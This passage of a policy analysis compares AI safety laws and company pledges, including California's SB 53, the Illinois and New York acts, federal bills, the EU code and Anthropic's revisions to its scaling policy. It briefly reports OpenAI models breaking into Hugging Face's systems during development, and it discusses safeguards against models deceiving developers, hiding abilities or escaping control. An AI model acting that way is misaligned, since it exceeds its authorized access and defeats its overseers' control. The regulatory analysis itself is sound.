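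In 2012 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, brought the first suit under the act, against Delta Air Lines, whose phone app had no privacy policy. The courts dismissed the case because a federal airline law preempted the act. AI developers' trade groups now want Congress to similarly preempt state AI laws.

A 2004 California law used the technique on drug companies' marketing. Their trade association, PhRMA, had adopted a voluntary code in 2002 that restricted gifts and entertainment for doctors. The law required every drug company to adopt a compliance program that included policies for following the code, and to declare publicly each year that it was complying. Each company also had to set a yearly limit on the value of gifts and promotional items for each doctor, but could choose the amount.

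When PhRMA revised its code, California gave drug companies six months to update their programs. PhRMA tightened the code from 2009, ending free pens and mugs, and California's requirement changed with it. California could not veto these revisions, unlike the CPSC with the toy standard. The drug law also set no penalty of its own, so the state would have had to sue under a more general statute.

### What SB 53 requires

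California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies the technique to AI by requiring what most of the companies it covers had already promised in Seoul. Lawmakers noted in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

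SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have to publish a framework. A fixed computing threshold can miss capable models trained efficiently, so a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

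The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its protection of unreleased model weights, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The White House commitments did not require tests or reports on internal models, so the law goes further on that point.

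But SB 53 sets no minimum for any of the ten items. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them. The developer must review its framework every year and can rewrite it at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Other duties give outsiders some ways to check compliance. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

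The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control.

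An exception protects statements that were made "in good faith" and were "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer tells the public that it monitors every test, but a software fault has switched off monitoring for some of them. If its executives had checked the logs and found nothing wrong, the exception would probably apply. If they believed the claim but had never checked, the statement would be honest but might not be reasonable, and the company could still be liable.

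SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation, and a company that does so by honest mistake has no equivalent defense. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The bill was originally tougher. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. That last change excluded the kind of incident that later occurred with OpenAI's models.

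### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it closer to California's law. The bill that legislators passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final act omits the ban and those penalties, as well as a requirement for annual outside audits that was in an earlier text.

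Illinois brought audits back with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties and dates in the table.

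| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

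Audits matter more under this kind of law than under most others. The state can punish a company only for violating its own safety policy, and much of what the policy covers happens on the company's computers. Without an auditor or a whistleblower, the attorney general may never learn of a violation.

The Illinois audit tests whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that exactly follows a weak one should pass. Similarly, chemical makers could earn Responsible Care certification without cutting their emissions.

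The three laws are otherwise much alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they share a "core regulatory template" and that Illinois's definitions and thresholds follow the other states'. Illinois added stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and barred its cities and counties from passing their own AI rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but was treating it as high because it could not rule this out.

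The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without safeguards that its framework required. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for protections to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

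OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in tests, and that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report.

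Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI can also be criticized for treating uncertainty differently across risks. It treated uncertainty about cybersecurity as a reason to assume the worst, but it ruled out the danger from long-range autonomy based on substitute tests and its staff's judgment, while admitting that it had no definitive test. The framework may have permitted that difference, and the autonomy tests may have been more reassuring, but a company taking a precautionary approach might have been expected to apply it to both.

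In court, much would depend on how a judge interprets an unclear framework, which SB 53 doesn't specify. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts tend to be cautious about imposing penalties under an unclear rule. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the good-faith exception should protect its public statements that it had complied, but the exception would not settle whether it actually had.

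OpenAI could also have avoided the question by amending its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. The law penalizes a company for ignoring a strict commitment in its framework, but not for deleting the commitment and explaining why.

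The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case over the release seems to have followed. The dispute remains officially unresolved, so developers still don't know how much care the wording of their own policies requires.

### Why California sued under an older law

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the models broke into computers but hurt nobody.

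If OpenAI's published framework promised continuous monitoring and the company did not provide it, as the state alleges, that could violate SB 53 separately from the reporting rule. However, the caption of the complaint the California Attorney General filed in November cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53.

The remedies may explain the choice. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty, while the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty per violation is smaller, but the state can argue that there were many violations. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place, so a state can use a company's framework as evidence in a deception suit even if it never seeks SB 53's $1 million penalty.

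### What a $1 million cap is worth

A penalty deters a company only if it costs more than the company saves by breaking the rule. The largest AI developers can earn $1 million very quickly, even at their 2025 revenue.

| Company | Reported revenue | Average per day | Time to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $102.3 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $1.1 billion | 78 seconds |
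| Meta | $51.2 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $557 million | Under 3 minutes |
| OpenAI | $4.3 billion, first half of 2025 | $24 million | About an hour |
| The smallest company that must publish a framework | $500 million a year | $1.4 million | About 17 hours |

The Alphabet and Meta figures come from the companies' quarterly results and are mostly advertising revenue. The Information reported the OpenAI figure, which is private and covers half a year. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, so it would now need less than an hour.

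Suppose a developer could comply with its framework only by delaying a model for a month and losing 5% of that month's revenue. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, that is about $36 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-five chance of paying the full $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $200,000. It would take about 180 such violations for the expected penalties to match the cost of the delay.

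The number of violations could change this calculation, as it did in New Mexico's cases against Meta. SB 53 sets a penalty "per violation" but doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that runs without a promised safeguard for 90 days might have committed one violation or 90, and a court might also count each model or each skipped test separately. Even the maximum penalty for 90 violations would be less than four days of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

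The cap alone therefore does little to deter a company of this size. An official finding that a developer had broken its framework could cost it more than the penalty, because customers, investors and injured people could cite the finding in their own disputes. Large customers may also avoid a supplier with a proven violation. These effects depend on the attorney general bringing a case, and so far no case has tested them.

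### The EU's code of practice

In the European Union, companies can choose whether to sign a code, but the AI Act binds them either way. Since August 2, 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

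Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to explain how a company can meet these duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter requires signatories to write a safety framework, have outside evaluators assess their models in most cases, and report serious incidents.

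The code is more demanding than SB 53 because it prescribes part of the framework's content. Every signatory must consider four dangers: help with weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also define in advance what level of risk it will accept and leave a margin for error. But it still sets that level itself, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

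About two dozen companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

Signing the code gives a company an easier way to prove compliance. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories followed the code and that it could take their adherence into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also promised not to treat signatories as in breach during the first year merely because they had not yet carried out every commitment.

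That year ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, which took in $350 billion in 2024, 3% would be about $10.5 billion, more than 10,000 times California's cap. The Commission does not seem to have fined any model developer yet, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It remains unclear how close to the maximum any fine would be.

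### The federal bills

In Washington, the main dispute has been over whether to block the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

His administration has also lobbied against particular bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill cleared a committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

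On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft would adopt many provisions of the state frontier laws but suspend for three years state laws on how companies develop models. Within two weeks, more than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the suspension, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would preempt state laws.

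Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, arrived in the House on July 23. Its basic duty is California's, since large developers would have to publish a framework and comply with it. But Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists several provisions that go beyond SB 53:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer comply with a nearly empty one.
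- Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- A developer that broke these framework and audit duties could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach that lasted 90 days could cost $90 million.
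- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. A developer that violated such an order could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

The verifier's task is the most significant departure, because the verifier would judge whether a company's commitments were good enough instead of whether the company kept them. This would also be hard to do, since there is no agreed way to weigh, say, a model's benefits to medicine against a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

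In exchange, the July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the target was the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would have preserved laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could still have brought its November suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

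Trahan changed course on November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new outline would make the federal law a floor, letting states keep more protective laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Politico, as cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The changes include wider incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

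Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises a question for supporters of a federal floor about who decides whether a state law is "more protective". SB 53 has no audit requirement, so it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in that respect. But it protects whistleblowers, which the July summary of the federal bill does not mention. A court could treat SB 53 as one law and strike all of it down, or compare the two provision by provision and keep the stronger parts.

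Industry groups object that a floor would leave companies with the same variety of state rules. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December panel that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety, where most duties apply only to the largest companies and the three state laws share a template. Fiefia, on the same panel, opposed a three-year suspension because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

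Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Under the June policy framework behind the draft, the rules would apply only to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

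Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision in court later, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington first and would let no other agency suspend the model. This would protect developers from a politically motivated order, a risk Anthropic has reason to take seriously after its dispute with the Pentagon, but it could also delay the response to an emergency. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and could displace parts of SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

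None of these bills has become law. Any that the current Congress does not pass before it ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Why a company may want the law to bind its rivals

Suppose a developer already spends $50 million a year on monitoring its models during training, and a rival spends nothing. A law requiring this monitoring would cost the rival $50 million a year and the developer nothing extra, removing the developer's competitive disadvantage. The developer would therefore support the law whether it cared about safety or only about market share.

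OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 fits both motives. OpenAI fought an earlier California bill, which would have required safety tests before the release of some models, until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training or testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These changes address the gap that its own models had exposed. They would also require other developers to take precautions that OpenAI said had caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation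 from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the staff, technology and review committees. He accepted that the precautions might still be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about costs a year earlier, when it was asking Newsom for fewer state requirements. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote.

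The strength of the entrenchment charge depends on which companies the new duties would cover. SB 53 requires a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model has no duties under it. If California kept those limits, the rules would mainly affect OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford them. Kimura's concern is more serious if lawmakers later extend the duties to smaller companies, or if a young developer crosses the revenue threshold long before it makes a profit.

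A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules that would burden it as much as they burden its rivals. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings with the California legislature, wrote on X that the company's claim to have supported SB 53 was "a little funny". But he welcomed the specific request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry as a whole, pointing out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

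Competition is the strongest reason to believe companies' stated reason for wanting such laws. A Google DeepMind employee, quoted by The Next Web, doubted that OpenAI's decision to pause some training made government action less necessary, since only the leading companies are in a position to ease off. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor its models during training if California leaves the law as it is.

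## Changing, withdrawing or drafting a pledge

Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the change. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the fullest record of how a company changes a pledge, because Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps the old ones on its website.

### Anthropic's pause promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into numbered levels and promised stronger ones as the company's models became more capable. If the models got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models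 capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation.

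The table draws on the update log that Anthropic (2026) maintains and on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause promise with a narrow exception |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and automated AI research |
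| 2.2 | May 2025 | Current security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No pause promise; risk reports and a public list of goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
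| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; at least 200 employees, no longer all staff with regular clearance, see fully unredacted risk reports |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, including on internal models that pose significant extra risks. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are "not hard commitments". Protecting model weights against theft by governments became a recommendation to the industry.

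Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting its pledge.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

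Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it conceded that this had not yet happened. It also cited the lack of federal regulation. Some of the safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights is "currently not possible".

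The people assessing a model were also under pressure to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Those judgments left room to skew the assessment, though that doesn't show anyone did so. Of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, this pressure depends least on predictions about what rivals will do.

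Williams and Freund compared Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred Anthropic's choice to drop the promise and explain why. But they thought it could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

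### Whether staff had called the promise binding

Critics object more to how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy than to the new one. In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the policy's sentence on pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses.

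Hubinger answers that he meant the policy stated plainly where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. The policy had always allowed revisions. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remark out of context. But he accepts that the policy's early text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they were. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism.

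The disagreement matters because Anthropic may have benefited from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, alleged that staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit safety-minded people and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agreed that the promise played some role in recruiting, but replied on regulation that the purpose had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked.

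Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view and credits Anthropic with announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

### When Anthropic met the threshold

In November 2026, soon after adopting the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Williams and Freund note that an earlier version of this measure had defined the highest research threshold in the old policy. Under the old promise, Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use its exception, but the new policy did not require a pause.

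Anthropic nevertheless slowed down through voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time", as Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, citing CNN, reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using newly trained models to build their successors.

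Mowshowitz had predicted in the spring that Anthropic would not take a long and costly pause, and promised to admit his error if it did. It is debatable whether six weeks is long enough to count. The delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length, and no outsider could have forced the company to pause or could stop it from resuming early.

### Amending openly, amending afterwards and departing silently

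A company that announces a change before acting on it takes the least legal risk. A plaintiff would still have to show that the company never meant to keep the old promise, or that it kept repeating the promise after abandoning it. Anthropic's critics might point out that, according to Thomas, staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025, and that the company was still advertising its "public commitment" in May. But discussing a replacement is not the same as deciding on it, and the board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. A lawsuit on this theory would need internal records showing an earlier decision.

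Openly changing a promise gives a company less protection when the change applies to what people have already handed over. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and in June it rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise had been false, that applying the new policy to old data was unfair, and that Gateway had deceived customers by not telling them of the change. The company settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms could be unfair or deceptive. The Gateway precedent is less useful for enforcing safety pledges, which usually protect people who have handed over nothing.

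Amending a pledge after breaking it does not undo the breach. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the interval to six months. It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk. If SB 53 had been in force and the company's framework under that law had included the deadline, the late tests would still have been a violation, however reasonable the new interval was. The disclosure might have reduced the penalty, but it would also have proved the violation.

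Even a change made openly can look convenient. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, eight days before it released the first model required to meet that standard. It published the amendment and argued that such insiders had little bearing on the risks in question, but outsiders had almost no time to test that argument before the release.

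A company takes the most legal risk when it departs from a pledge without saying so, because each time it repeats the pledge it makes a false statement about its current conduct. If executives know about the departure, investors also gain the evidence of intent they usually lack.

Concern for reputation pushes companies toward silence instead. Anthropic's announcement brought headlines about broken promises, while hundreds of firms let their 2020 climate targets disappear and almost nobody noticed. A company that expects nobody to check may therefore find silence less damaging, even though the law treats it more harshly.

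### Why stronger enforcement can mean weaker promises

Suppose a promise would bring a company $10 million in goodwill and recruits, but there is a 20% chance that the company will later have to break it. If a breach would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $4 million and the promise is worth making. If a breach would cost $100 million, the expected cost is $20 million and the company will say nothing or write something vague. At that higher breach cost, a rival with a 2% chance of breaking the promise would still make it, because its expected cost would be $2 million.

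Heavier consequences for breaking a pledge reduce the number of promises but make the remaining ones more believable. The loss is greatest where even a careful company cannot predict what it will need to do. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues that a rigid commitment can force a company to take a costly step that turns out to do little for safety. Mowshowitz replies that people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them.

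Climate pledges provide some evidence of how legal risk affects what companies say publicly. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 large companies, and roughly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. The survey could not show how much of this was due to legal risk. There is clearer evidence from Canada, which in June 2024 began requiring companies to have adequate proof for environmental claims, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Within days the Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers that had promised net-zero emissions from their operations by 2050, removed almost everything from its website. It said the law left companies unsure what they could say. Greenpeace had already accused the group of misleading advertising, so some of the removed claims may have been misleading. The episode shows that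 companies can react quickly to such rules, but not whether the public lost accurate information.

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could also discourage specific pledges. A developer's lawyers may prefer "we test our models" to "we monitor every test". The evidence so far is mixed. Since the law took effect, Anthropic has promised less but published more, including its regular risk reports. But the law and the EU's code require some of the information in those reports, so the reports don't show what the company would disclose voluntarily. Nobody seems to have compared what developers volunteered before and after the law.

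### Keeping the voluntary policy out of the legal one

A developer can also keep its ambitious promises in one document and its legal duties in another. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 3.0 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

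There are good reasons for the split, since a voluntary policy can go further than the law requires, and engineers can revise it without checking whether each new sentence creates a penalty. But the split also lets a company advertise a stronger policy than the one the state enforces. Nathan Calvin of Encode made this criticism of Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes him as calling Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei responded to Calvin's wider list of complaints by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53.

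Separating a voluntary policy from the compliance document would have mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the Midas Project relied on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance document counts under SB 53, a watchdog has to find the same safeguard in that document. California could argue that a voluntary policy is also a framework, because the law defines one broadly as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. No court has decided whether it is. The ban on false statements is harder to avoid, because it covers a developer's public statements about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

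### The choices in drafting a pledge

**A measurable trigger** lets outsiders see when a duty has begun, but it is hard to find one that still measures the danger years later. Anthropic redefined its research threshold in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic announced it had met the threshold a day after publishing a report that its newest model had not. Both can be true, because the announcement concerned Anthropic's overall progress and the report concerned one model. An event, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, is easier to recognize than a level of ability, but by then something has already gone wrong.

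**Evidence to publish** lets others check the result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a useful model. In February the company set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws, and the company promised a report comparing the two. In October it declared the goal complete and kept the original wording on the page, though it judged its own success. Publishing evidence can help attackers and competitors, so a drafter may need to let the company withhold some of it.

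An outside reviewer addresses that weakness. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with close personal ties to its staff, but version 3.0 required a review only if a report covered highly capable models and Anthropic's own leaders or trustees judged it significantly redacted. Reviews on a fixed schedule would take that decision away from the company, but they would cost more, and few organizations have the expertise to do them.

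**Notice before amendment** gives staff, customers and officials time to object. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. This is stricter than SB 53, which allows 30 days after the change, but it does not guarantee time for objections. A waiting period can keep a company bound by a bad rule, so a drafter could require one only for changes that weaken protection.

**Conditions on rivals' conduct** make a demanding promise easier to keep and give competitors a reason to match it. They also give the company an excuse to weaken the promise because, as Anthropic admits, it can seldom see what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it publicly acknowledges the change. A drafter could also require the outside checker to agree that the condition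 has been met.

**A remedy** gives someone the power to act on a breach. A company can give the checker that power by signing a contract with it, as companies did with unions in the Bangladesh Accord. A fixed payment for each breach is simple, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the company instead of reasonably estimating the loss. An order to stop the breach is safer and closer to the pledge's purpose, but companies will resist it because it could halt their main product.

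Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains a sentence that could use all six. The company writes that "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. A company could keep that promise by discussing a pause for ten minutes and deciding against it. In a contract with an outside evaluator, an enforceable version might read:

> If a model in training or testing gains access to a computer system the company has not authorized it to use, the company will stop training and testing that model within 24 hours of the first sign of the access in its logs. The company will resume only after the evaluator confirms in writing that the company has found and fixed the cause. Within 30 days of the incident, the company will publish an account of it and the evaluator's decision. These duties apply whatever other developers do. The company may weaken this clause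 only by publishing the new wording 90 days before it takes effect, and the old wording will govern any incident that began before then. The evaluator may take a breach to arbitration, and the arbitrator may order the company to stop training or testing the model.

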